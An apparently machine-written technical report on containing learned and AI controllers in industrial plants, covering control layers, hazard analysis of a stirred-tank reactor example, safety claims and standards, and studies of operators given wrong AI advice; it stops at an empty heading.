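# Runtime monitors and architectural containment for AI controllers in industrial plants

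## Industrial control, learned controllers and the kinds of safeguard

Process control automatically adjusts an industrial plant to keep its temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where its operators want them. Refineries, power stations, water works and large cooling systems all depend on it. For most of its history, engineers have written the control rules themselves. Some now give part of the job to a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. One example is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from a numerical score that rewards good results. Nobody can yet verify a learned controller as thoroughly as conventional control logic, so engineers surround it with more familiar kinds of safeguard. The hard part is showing that those safeguards would work if something went wrong.

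### The layers of plant control

In an automatic control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, logic compares it with a target, and an actuator, usually a valve or a pump, makes the correction. *Control systems*, guidance from Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also covers the operator's screens and alarms, and the electricity and compressed air supplies that the equipment depends on.

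The basic process control system is the set of conventional controllers that keep the plant at its set values, the target numbers for each temperature, level or flow, in normal running. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that one design dominates here, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It takes the gap e between set value and measurement and calculates a command u:

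u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The three terms respond to how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Three constants completely determine the controller's behaviour, so an engineer can work out on paper what it will do with any reading.

In many plants, a supervisory layer chooses the set values by looking for the most profitable way to run. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes the usual hierarchy, in which real-time optimisation at the top solves the economic problem and passes the solution down as a reference for the controllers below. Those may be PID controllers, or they may use model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will behave next and picks the best sequence of control moves within stated limits.

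The safety instrumented system is separate from all this. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, which bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel with two pressure gauges that feed a programmable safety controller, which can close a shutdown valve. An automatic shutdown of this kind is called a trip. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to act to prevent harm, and demands on the safety instrumented system are rare in a well-run plant. Basic control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, while the trip protects the wider safe operating limits. Alarms come between the two and give an operator the chance to step in before a trip.

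Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017) reproduces a diagram from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, that shows these defences as concentric layers. The process design is at the centre. Around it are basic control, alarms and operators, safety instrumented systems and mechanical protection, then equipment that limits the damage, and finally the emergency response of the plant and the surrounding community.

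This arrangement works only if the layers fail independently. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. This applies to sensors and wiring, and also to power supplies, rooms and maintenance crews, because sharing any of these can produce a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two or more safeguards. Some owners have been tempted to combine control and safety in one modern digital system. The trade publication Control Global says that today's systems are far more robust than their predecessors, but that this does not qualify them to do both jobs. Good performance in normal running likewise does not justify weakening the protective layer behind a learned controller.

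The control layer still affects safety when it is separate from the trip. Where failures of ordinary control can increase the number of demands on the trip, HSE expects designers to have considered how, and how often, the control system fails. With a learned controller, the assessor may have a well-tested trip but no sound estimate of how often it will have to act.

### Where a learned controller sits

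A learned controller can replace the conventional one and drive a valve directly, or it can supply setpoints to a conventional controller. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) describes both designs. In the second, a model predictive controller works out the control actions, which keeps a conventional layer between the neural network and the plant. Bloor and colleagues also describe a more limited role, in which the learned component tunes a PID controller that otherwise works as before.

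An AI controller can run in advisory mode, where it recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, grades AI systems by how much they may do without a person's approval. Systems in the lowest grade only supply information, and those in the next suggest actions that an operator must accept before they take effect. A system with limited control can move a single actuator or change a parameter up to a fixed limit. A fully autonomous system plans long sequences of actions across several connected systems. Adelard expects full autonomy to be acceptable only where the AI has no bearing on safety or where outside constraints limit everything it can do.

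The choice of position affects performance as well as safety. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the supervisory position on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes the model set new purity targets, a limiter slowed the changes, and an unchanged conventional layer adjusted the flows. When the column had to reach a new target away from its usual conditions, the model's accumulated error was at most about 36% of that of a well-tuned model predictive controller. When the column only had to hold steady against disturbances, the error was about ten times the conventional controller's. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one simulated column and chiefly one language model. It is still a reason not to assume that a controller that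 outperforms the existing one at one task will do so across all of a plant's work.

Common practice is more cautious than Rosenthal's set-up. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, places predictive models near the plant, mostly to spot faults and forecast maintenance. It places language models in the business offices, where they work on exported data. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

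### What training changes

With a PID controller the engineer decides the behaviour and then implements it. With a learned controller the engineer decides what to reward. Bloor and colleagues write the task as a search for a policy π, a rule that takes the state x of the plant (its temperatures and concentrations, say) and returns commands u (flows, valve positions). Training looks for the policy that minimises the expected total cost

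E[ Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) ]

where φ charges each step for missed targets or wasted energy. Safety enters as a side condition: at each step the state should stay inside an allowed region with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual methods for training under constraints, however, satisfy them only in expectation, and Bloor and colleagues consider that insufficient for most engineering systems. A policy can have an excellent average and still, on one run in ten thousand, cook the reactor.

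A learned controller depends on its training data as much as on its reward. In a typical case, the 2025 study *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* trained a controller for a factory's compressed air entirely in a simulation set up with measurements from the real system. It reported energy savings of about 4% against the installed control logic, and savings of that size explain the interest in learned controllers. But because the controller was trained only in simulation, any error in the simulation could affect its behaviour.

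Adelard explains how this affects assurance. Conventional software starts from a specification of what the system should do on every input, and engineers trace each requirement into the design and test it there. A learned component usually has no complete specification, so the training data stand in for one. If someone could write a complete specification, they could probably build the function without AI. Engineers also cannot find the part of the trained network that implements a given requirement. Testing provides limited assurance because the output may jump between two similar inputs, so passing both tests is little evidence about the inputs in between.

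Adelard expects retraining a network to require much more extensive retesting than correcting conventional code. A programmer who corrects a line of code can usually show which functions the change affects, but new training data can alter a network's response to every input, including inputs unrelated to the fault. The consultancy thinks a safety justification is infeasible in most cases for controllers that keep learning in service. Control researchers tend to see continued learning as a benefit. Zhuo (2026), for example, lists adaptation through online adjustment among the advantages of a learned method in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*.

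Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. That may be somewhat too pessimistic for process plants. Many of Adelard's examples concern images, where the possible inputs are practically endless and nobody can define a pedestrian in code. A reactor controller reads perhaps a dozen instruments, and its engineers can state the forbidden temperatures exactly. But they cannot state the right command for every combination of readings and recent history, so the main conclusion still holds, and the safety argument has to rest on the equipment around the controller.

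### The kinds of safeguard

Engineers have six main ways of containing a learned controller, and most designs combine several.

- Offline use keeps the AI away from the running plant, so that it works on recorded or simulated data and people check the results before anything changes; advisory mode is the nearest step beyond this.
- Isolation separates the computer that runs the AI from the networks that carry control and safety signals, and restricts what can pass between them.
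- A runtime monitor checks the controller's inputs, internal state or outputs, or the plant itself, while the controller runs.
- Command limits cap how large a command can be or how fast it can change, and a safety filter goes further by turning an unsafe command into a nearby safe one.
- When a monitor rejects the learned controller, a fallback controller takes over, one that is simpler and that engineers understand better.
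- An independent trip shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a safety limit, whichever controller is in charge.

Myklebust and colleagues show how several of these safeguards fit together in a diagram adapted from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions. A supervisory component compares the trained model's outputs with a safe range and can restrict them through limiting logic or switch to a backup. The diagram puts the AI inside the safety function, which they expect to be rare, but the same parts can surround an AI that does ordinary control.

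Each safeguard's contribution depends on the claim that the plant's owner wants to make. Adelard distinguishes three claims: that no output of the AI can cause harm, that other components will prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it introduces. Command limits can support the first claim, provided that every combination of permitted commands is safe. As Adelard observes, a random number generator with the same limits would also satisfy this claim, so the owner must still show that the AI is worth having. Monitors, fallback controllers and trips support the second claim, which requires evidence that they act correctly and in time.

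### What British industry reports

HSE holds that Britain's existing health and safety legislation applies whatever the technology, and that any use of AI which affects safety at work needs a risk assessment and suitable controls. It is harder to find out what owners do about this, and HSE's own staff have made the broadest attempt so far.

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected examples of AI use from HSE staff, who entered cases they knew of into a database, and from an anonymous online survey of people in industry. The seven-question survey ran from August to November 2024, and the team distributed it mainly through LinkedIn. After removing 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, the team had 247 use cases from 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey.

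An automated classifier then sorted the free-text descriptions and put about 52 of the 247 cases (21.0%) under control of plant or equipment. Only some of these cases concern process plant, such as AI models that set limits on fill levels and monitor for overpressure. The category also covers autonomous vehicles, robots and drones, and the sectors most strongly represented in it were construction, logistics and manufacturing. On a sample of 100 descriptions, the classifier's accuracy was 84%, plus or minus seven percentage points. Another 82 cases fell under "Other", which may include further process controllers.

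Respondents named familiar safeguards: parallel safety systems without AI, continuous monitoring of the AI's performance against expected values, and automatic shutdown or fallback when the system detects an error. Many relied on a person to approve important decisions. Chambers and colleagues do not report how many respondents named each measure, and none of the seven questions covered whether a safeguard had ever had to act or what happened when it did. The respondents were self-selected, and their knowledge of AI varied widely. Because the survey records only what people said they do, it shows that the main kinds of safeguard are known outside the research literature, but not whether any of them works.

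### The reactor example

We illustrate the safeguards with an invented continuous stirred-tank reactor. Reactant flows steadily into a vessel, a stirrer mixes the contents, product flows out, and coolant in a jacket around the vessel carries heat away. Researchers, including Zhuo, often test controllers on this kind of plant, and Bloor and colleagues use temperature, concentration, coolant flow and reactant feed in their introductory example. The numbers that follow are made up.

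The reaction releases heat, and it runs faster as the vessel gets hotter. Cooling also increases, but only in proportion to the temperature difference between vessel and coolant, so past a certain point the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The rising temperature then speeds up the reaction, which raises the temperature further. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The reactor in this invented example normally runs at 80 °C. Its safety instrumented system, which has its own temperature sensor, logic and shut-off valve, trips the plant at 95 °C by stopping the feed. Above 110 °C the reactor is in runaway.

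A learned controller reads the plant's instruments once a minute and sends two setpoints, one for reactant feed and one for coolant flow. Conventional flow controllers in the basic process control system move the valves to match. The network is already trained and does not change in service. The fallback is a conventional temperature controller, which can hold the vessel at 80 °C with a conservative feed rate but makes less product.

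If the temperature in such a vessel were rising by 5 °C a minute, it would go from normal running to the trip in three minutes, enough time for only about three commands. A dangerous command can also look normal. A high feed rate is harmless with plenty of coolant, and a low coolant flow is harmless when little reactant is coming in, but the two together can heat the vessel towards 95 °C even when each value is well inside its permitted range.

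## Deciding which failures the safeguards must catch

Before choosing limits or monitors for the reactor, its engineers need to list the ways the learned controller could do harm. Hazard analysis normally builds such a list from knowledge of how each component responds to its inputs and how it breaks. Adelard points out that engineers lack this knowledge for a trained network, because nobody can identify all the inputs that will make it fail, and often nobody has defined what would count as a failure. The analysis therefore has to start from the controller's outputs. A controller that can send only two numbers to the plant can get them wrong in a limited number of ways, whatever happens inside the network. Adelard accepts that engineers may gain some confidence that their list of failure modes is complete when an AI has such limited control, although they will still struggle to predict when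 each failure will occur.

### From outputs to safeguards

The engineer lists everything the AI can influence, asks how each output could be wrong, traces what the plant would do next, and assigns a safeguard that can act before harm occurs.

For the reactor, the list of influences begins with the feed and coolant setpoints. It should also include the operators who watch the controller's display, any alarms the controller can raise, and the trip, which has to act more often if control is poor. Indirect influence is easy to miss. In Adelard's example, an AI that only analyses logs cannot trip anything, but an operator may draw the wrong conclusion from its diagnosis.

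Six questions about each setpoint cover most of what can go wrong.

| How the output is wrong | What could happen in the reactor | Where to look for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Excess feed releases more heat than the jacket can remove; excess coolant chills the vessel, so unreacted material builds up | Upper limits on both setpoints |
| Too low | Too little coolant lets the temperature climb; too little feed mainly costs production | A lower limit on coolant |
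| Late | Extra coolant arrives after the temperature has already climbed | A timer that transfers control when a command is overdue |
| Frozen | The last two setpoints stay in force while conditions change | A check that commands still respond to the plant |
| Oscillating | Feed and coolant swing within their ranges, and the temperature swings with them | A limit on how fast setpoints can change |
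| Plausible but wrong | A permitted feed and a permitted coolant flow together overheat the vessel | A check on the combination, with the trip behind it |

Engineers should not label one direction "safe" too quickly, as the unreacted material in the first row shows. When the vessel is too cold, the reaction slows while the feed continues, so reactant accumulates. When the vessel warms up again, this reactant can release its heat faster than the jacket can remove it.

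Oscillation needs more attention in a learned controller than in a conventional one because, as Adelard notes, learned controllers can be unusually sensitive to noise and may swing their output even when the true signal is constant. A frozen output is difficult to spot because a working controller also sends nearly the same numbers every minute when conditions are steady. A plausible but wrong output may produce no visible symptom until the temperature moves.

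The team should repeat the questions for start-up, shutdown and changes of product, when the plant's state may differ most from the training data.

### Adapting the established methods

Process engineers already have methods for this work, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to each flow, temperature or signal. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adds guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The paper's example is a self-driving factory vehicle rather than a process plant. Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits something. Chambers works in HSE's Science Division, but the proposals are not HSE policy.

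For a reactor, the new words will probably help teams find causes more than deviations. "More feed" already describes what reaches the vessel, and "drift" is one reason the controller might command it. No agreed vocabulary exists yet, and Adelard lists guide words for AI failures among the topics that still need research. Meanwhile, it advises teams to study the system from several angles, such as its architecture, its control relationships, the operators' tasks and the supply chain.

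Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) starts from the components instead. The team scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. In Chambers's worksheet, a vision system that misreads its surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest of four failures. A malicious attack on the sensor inputs has the greatest severity, 10, but comes last with 160 because its likelihood score is low. The likelihood score is the least reliable of the three for a learned controller, which may have little failure history, and retraining can make even that history irrelevant. A team should therefore consider the most severe failures separately, whatever their combined score.

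Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident sequence starts, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand. In one of Chambers's examples, the sequence starts when drift causes a navigation error, which happens once in ten years. Four safeguards reduce the estimated collision rate to one in a million per year, below the target of one in 100,000.

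That arithmetic holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and the worksheet gives reasons to doubt that they do. The vehicle's anomaly detector may share training data with the AI it checks, and both the remote override and the emergency stop button need an operator to react. If the team gives the anomaly detector no credit and counts the operator only once, the same figures produce one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. Chambers concludes that engineers cannot assume independence between protection layers when AI is involved. The starting frequency is also doubtful because drift, unlike a random fault, persists. Once conditions have moved away from the training data, the controller may make the same mistake every day until someone intervenes.

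Safeguards in a process plant must account for hardware faults, which Chambers's study left out to concentrate on the AI. Adelard considers unexpected behaviour more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, and the failure of another component can produce such inputs. A broken instrument may therefore start the accident sequence and also make the learned controller more likely to behave unexpectedly.

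### One row for the reactor

Suppose the temperature sensor used by the learned controller sticks at 78 °C, below the normal 80 °C. The vessel appears cool, so the controller raises the feed and reduces the coolant. A minute later the reading has not changed, so the controller makes both changes again. Each setpoint remains within its permitted range.

| Entry | Content of the row |
|---|---|
| Signal under study | Feed and coolant setpoints sent to the flow controllers |
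| Guide word | Plausible but wrong |
| Deviation | Feed rises and coolant falls, each within its range |
| Possible causes | Stuck temperature sensor; conditions missing from the training simulation; no identifiable cause |
| Consequence | At 5 °C a minute, the vessel goes from 80 °C to the trip point in three minutes and to 110 °C in six |
| Existing safeguards | The independent trip at 95 °C; an alarm at 90 °C that uses the stuck sensor |
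| Credit | The trip counts; the alarm does not |
| Actions | Limit feed according to measured coolant flow; compare the temperature reading with a second sensor; give the fallback controller a sensor of its own |

The six-minute estimate is optimistic because the reaction speeds up as the vessel heats. Even with a working sensor, the operator would have only one minute between the alarm at 90 °C and the trip.

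The sensor matters more than the neural network in this row. A PID controller would also cut the coolant if its temperature reading stuck below target, because its integral term keeps growing while the apparent gap persists. Handing over to the fallback would achieve little if both controllers used the same sensor. An engineer can calculate the PID controller's response to a stuck reading beforehand, but the learned controller's response may be unknown until someone tests it.

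The team cannot close the row by fitting a better sensor, because that would not address the second and third possible causes. A learned controller may produce the same dangerous pair of setpoints for a reason nobody can identify, so at least one safeguard has to work whatever the cause. A limit that ties feed to measured coolant flow does this, and so does the trip. But the trip is the last automatic protection before runaway, and if the design relies on it alone, every such mistake places a demand on it.

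### What each safety claim requires

The engineer can use Adelard's three claims about a failure of the AI (tolerance, prevention or a net reduction in risk) to complete each row, and different rows can rest on different claims. Under all three, the owner must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety law. That means asking whether a conventional solution would do better.

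An engineer who claims that the plant can tolerate the failure must establish the full range of the AI's outputs and show that the plant stays safe under all of them. Something other than the AI must set the bounds, such as a cap in conventional software or a mechanical stop on a valve. For the reactor, the engineer could try to find a maximum feed and a minimum coolant flow that together always keep the vessel below 95 °C, even with warm coolant or a more concentrated feed than usual. Fixed limits this strict might be enough to support the claim, but they could also remove most of the extra production that justified the controller. If the engineer instead claims that the AI has no connection with any safety function, Adelard requires a careful demonstration of independence that includes the people who act on the AI's information.

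An engineer who claims that other components prevent the hazard must show that something detects the problem, by monitoring the AI's operating conditions, internal state or outputs, and that the plant can then reach a safe state in the time left. A conventional monitor generally cannot determine the best command, so it has to check whether a command is safe. In process control, the conventional loop that the learned controller replaced can often stay in place as a backup. Adelard therefore seems too pessimistic in expecting that a conventional backup will rarely be available and that a person will take over in most cases. However, as Adelard recognises, if conventional control does the job adequately, the owner has to explain why adding AI keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable.

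When an owner claims that a controller's benefit outweighs its risk, Adelard counts only benefits that remove hazards or reduce risk, such as sparing workers a dangerous task or detecting faults earlier. Higher reactor output and energy savings do not count. A learned controller that kept the temperature steadier and so reduced demands on the trip might count, but the owner would need to measure that improvement against the existing controller and subtract any new risks, including those from spurious trips. Adelard doubts that a marginal improvement over part of the operating range would be enough if the controller also brings significant new ways to fail.

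The stuck-sensor row belongs under prevention. The plant cannot tolerate the dangerous pair of setpoints, and extra product does not compensate for a runaway.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. A neural network that decides when to trip the reactor would be part of the safety function, but the learned controller in the example is outside it, and a conventional trip provides the protection. The report also covers AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

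The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes conventional protection around AI, but the report concentrates on AI used within safety systems or in developing them. It is therefore less directly useful to the designer of a learned process controller than its scope suggests, and the designer still depends mainly on the existing functional safety standards.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the text unchanged, includes an example classification with six levels of use. This report adds the reactor examples below.

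| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system whose function can make automated decisions | An AI tool drafts the trip logic |
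| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, without automated decisions by the function | An AI tool drafts a diagnostic display for the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned controller causes extra trips |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation and behaviour control that prevent any effect on it | An offline tool analyses recorded temperatures |

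A second scale rates the technology by how far engineers can assure its safety. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods where those standards are insufficient, and Class III technology has no known adequate methods. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, even when the software library that runs them belongs to Class I.

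Owners have a strong incentive to claim level D rather than level C. At level D, engineers can apply existing risk-reduction concepts to all three technology classes, and the AI may even learn in service. At level C, the AI must stop learning before deployment, and Class III technology has no known route to sufficient risk reduction. The learned reactor controller looks like level C, because ISO/IEC's own example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. To move it to level D, the owner would have to show, beyond providing a separate trip, that command limits or other controls prevent the AI's mistakes from affecting the trip's work.

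The boundary can easily become unclear. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Operators can use the forecast to act early, and an independent shutdown system closes the valves if the hydrogen concentration reaches the flammable limit. The paper assigns the AI to level D because it has no part in the shutdown function.

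The level D classification seems generous. The forecast is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown and so lower the demand rate, which matches the example for level C. The AI and the shutdown function also read the same inputs, so a failed hydrogen sensor could mislead the operators and also keep the shutdown system from detecting the hazard. The separate logic supports Flehmig and colleagues' argument that faults in the AI's input checks or monitor cannot compromise the shutdown function, but an assessor should not accept level D on the basis of separate logic alone.

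TR 5469 is guidance. Flehmig and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a committee draft and report no existing standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems. Owners should be wary of planning a project around the publication of TS 22440, because TR 5469 itself appeared in January 2024, after Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, had expected it in the summer of 2023.

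### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn against using language models for safety decisions, mainly because the models are unreliable. A language model can produce a plausible but false reading or explanation, and an operator who believes it may run the plant in an unsafe condition. The agencies also note that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different responses. This undermines a hazard study, because a model that answered a test question safely may later answer the same question differently.

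The warning clearly rules out using a language model to decide whether to trip the reactor or bypass an alarm. It is harder to tell whether the warning also covers a model that selects production targets, as in Rosenthal's distillation experiment. That has to be decided from the hazard study, not from the name of the task. If a wrong target can move the plant towards its safety limit, choosing the target is in effect a safety decision, unless other equipment makes every permitted choice safe.

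### European legal duties

In the European Union, the legal position depends partly on whether an AI system counts as a "safety component". *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) compares the definitions of this term in two laws. It quotes the AI Act as covering a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, adds the condition that the product must be able to function without the component, or with a normal component in its place.

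A neural network that decides when to trip would perform a safety function under the AI Act's definition. The learned reactor controller performs no safety function, but it could still meet the definition if its malfunction endangers people. Its status under the Machinery Regulation is less clear, even where the plant's equipment counts as machinery. The controller helps run the process and is not an added protective device, but a conventional controller could replace it.

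An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes some safety components. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). An owner should determine the controller's classification and which date applies before finalizing the design, and should review both if the AI later takes over a task that the hazard study had assigned to conventional equipment.

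## Keeping the AI offline or advisory

Every row of the reactor's hazard study starts with a wrong setpoint reaching the plant. An owner can give the AI no means of sending setpoints directly, so that its output has to pass a person or a separate check first. Four arrangements do this, and they differ in what a mistake can still cause.

### Four arrangements

Offline analysis uses exported data and has no live link to the plant. An engineer might copy a month of temperatures and flows to an office computer and have the AI estimate which feed rate would have made the most product. The AI cannot move a valve, and engineers can build the export link so that data flow only out of the plant. If the estimate is wrong, the engineer may still adopt a bad feed rate and keep it for months.

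In shadow running, the AI receives live readings, but its commands go to a log while the existing controller runs the plant. The commands can cause harm only if they reach the plant anyway, for example through a configuration error or because an operator sees them on a screen and copies them. Shadow running doesn't test how the AI handles the consequences of its own commands. If the AI would have raised the feed at 10:00 but the existing controller left it alone, the 10:01 reading reflects the existing controller's choice, and the log can't show how the AI would have handled the warmer vessel that its command would have produced. A month of sensible log entries is therefore fair evidence about single decisions in ordinary conditions, but poor evidence about oscillation or recovery from the AI's own mistakes.

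In advisory mode, the AI can cause any action that an operator is able to take and might be persuaded to take. These may include actions that a controller with direct access could not cause, because limits on the AI's commands do not automatically apply to setpoints that an operator types in.

The fourth arrangement suits longer plans. The AI proposes a sequence of setpoints, a simulator predicts the result, and the plan goes to the plant only if the predicted temperatures stay within limits. A dangerous plan gets through if the simulator wrongly predicts that it is safe, or if the plant has changed since the check.

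### When checking is easier than searching

Suppose the reactor has to change from one product to another over twelve hours, and each hour the planner can choose among ten feed rates and ten coolant flows. That gives 100 combinations an hour and 100¹², or 10²⁴, possible plans. Nobody can try them all, but it takes only one simulation to check whether the vessel stays cool enough under a given plan. The check doesn't depend on how the AI found the plan or whether a better one exists, so for problems like this it matters much less that nobody can explain the network.

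Adelard notes that many proposed nuclear applications of AI are in design and maintenance, where verifying the output may be more feasible than during operation. Engineers usually have more time at those stages.

Advisory mode works much less well for diagnosis during an upset. To confirm that the AI has named the right cause, an operator has to read the alarms and trends, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis unaided. Advice that changes every minute is similarly hard to check. Operator approval is therefore a real check on some tasks but little more than a formality on others.

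The simulator can also be wrong in the same way as the AI. The jacket removes heat at a rate

Q = UA(T − T_c)

where T is the vessel temperature, T_c the coolant temperature, A the area of the jacket wall and U a measure of how easily heat crosses it. With coolant at 20 °C and the vessel at 80 °C, the difference is 60 °C. Now suppose that deposits on the wall have cut U by 20% and the simulator still assumes a clean jacket. Removing the same heat takes a difference of 60/0.8 = 75 °C, which puts the vessel at 95 °C, the trip point. The temperature would keep climbing from there, while the simulator predicts a steady 80 °C.

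If the AI trained on that simulator, it learned to rely on cooling that the real jacket cannot supply, and the check repeats the error. Searching through many plans makes this worse, since the search favours high-scoring plans and some score highly only because the simulator overstates the cooling. A better check uses a separate model, fitted to recent plant data and run with pessimistic values for heat transfer. Even a good simulator cannot fully prove that a plan is safe, so operators should also compare its predictions with the real temperatures as the plan proceeds, and abandon the plan when the two diverge.

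Operators can supply knowledge that the simulator lacks. Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* describes a pilot in which integrators connect an AI controller to a simulator in a conference room, and operators watch all its decisions through a typical workday. An operator who remembers how the jacket performs late in a production run might object to a command that looks fine in the simulator. But a typical workday includes few of the conditions that a hazard study examines, and a plausible but wrong pair of setpoints may also look fine to an experienced observer.

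### Whether a person makes the AI harmless

Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) count advisory and planning systems as safety-related in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study that the assurance company DNV carried out for Norway's offshore safety regulator. They explain that wrong information can lead to a wrong operational decision and then to an accident. They therefore reject the argument, sometimes made by owners, that an advisory system cannot cause an accident because it does nothing by itself. They add that systems once considered advisory have become more critical as staff base more decisions on software.

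Markussen and colleagues treat human override as a possible barrier. It works only if the person notices that something is wrong, and an AI that meets conditions outside its training may not raise an alarm. The person also needs enough time and a deep understanding of the process. Markussen and colleagues consider understanding the process more important in most cases than understanding the AI.

Bad data can mislead both the software and the operator supervising it. In the stuck-sensor example, the operator's screen also shows 78 °C, so advice to raise the feed looks correct. A second thermometer would help the operator more than an explanation of the neural network would.

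An advisory AI can also cause harm by failing to warn the operator. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. An operator who is used to being warned may assume the reactor is healthy when no warning comes.

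### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, directly tested the effect of wrong advice. Twenty chemical engineering students ran a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant for control research. Each faced two alarm floods, in which a single fault sets off more alarms than a person can work through. A diagnostic tool named the right cause in one flood and a wrong cause in the other. It listed possible causes with confidence percentages and left the students to work out the remedy. The students believed the tool was an AI, but a member of the research team operated it. The students could find the true cause from the alarms and trends, and the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong.

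When the diagnosis was wrong, the average time to a corrective action rose from 64 to 141 seconds for one fault and from 68 to 174 seconds for the other. The students understood the state of the plant less well and said they trusted the tool less. Ung reports that 85% of them still followed the wrong diagnosis. The longer delays suggest that many sensed a conflict but could not resolve it.

The 85% figure probably overstates how often students obeyed the AI. Ung graded each corrective action as right or wrong and reports an odds ratio of 6.93 in favour of the correct diagnosis. That ratio matches 11 right actions out of 20 with a correct diagnosis and 3 out of 20 with a wrong one. If those are the counts, nine students failed even with good advice, so some of the seventeen failures with bad advice may reflect the difficulty of the task. The experiment had no group working without the tool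 to measure that difficulty. Even so, the drop from eleven right actions to three is large.

An earlier experiment by Ung, also with twenty participants, compared working with a reliable tool to working without one. The tool reduced mental workload and improved awareness of the plant's state when the alarms did not point clearly to a cause, but it had no significant benefit when they did.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to measure the effects of decision support. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. One group had an ordinary alarm list, a second had prioritised alarms, a third also had procedures on screen, and a fourth had all of this plus AI advice. In two scenarios with pressure faults in a tank, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than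 the group with procedures but no AI, and set off fewer alarms. In the third scenario, where the reactor was at risk of overheating during an alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its results did not otherwise differ significantly.

Error rates did not differ significantly between those two groups in any scenario, but prioritising the alarms did reduce errors during the flood. Neither result is firm, because each group had about twenty people and there were dozens of comparisons. An owner should still try prioritising alarms before adding AI, since it appeared to help in the most demanding scenario and the AI did not.

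Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without AI advice on the same simulator. The two papers come from one project and probably share many participants, so they should not count as independent evidence. People with the AI reported less workload and responded faster, but they recovered the plant about as well as the others and had lower situational awareness. The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that awareness increased.

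Abbas and colleagues also treated the AI's suggested values as ideal and judged participants by how closely they followed them. An operator who correctly rejected a bad suggestion would therefore score badly. This matters little when the advice is right, but a plant that assessed its staff this way would discourage the checking that advisory mode depends on.

### Evidence from other work

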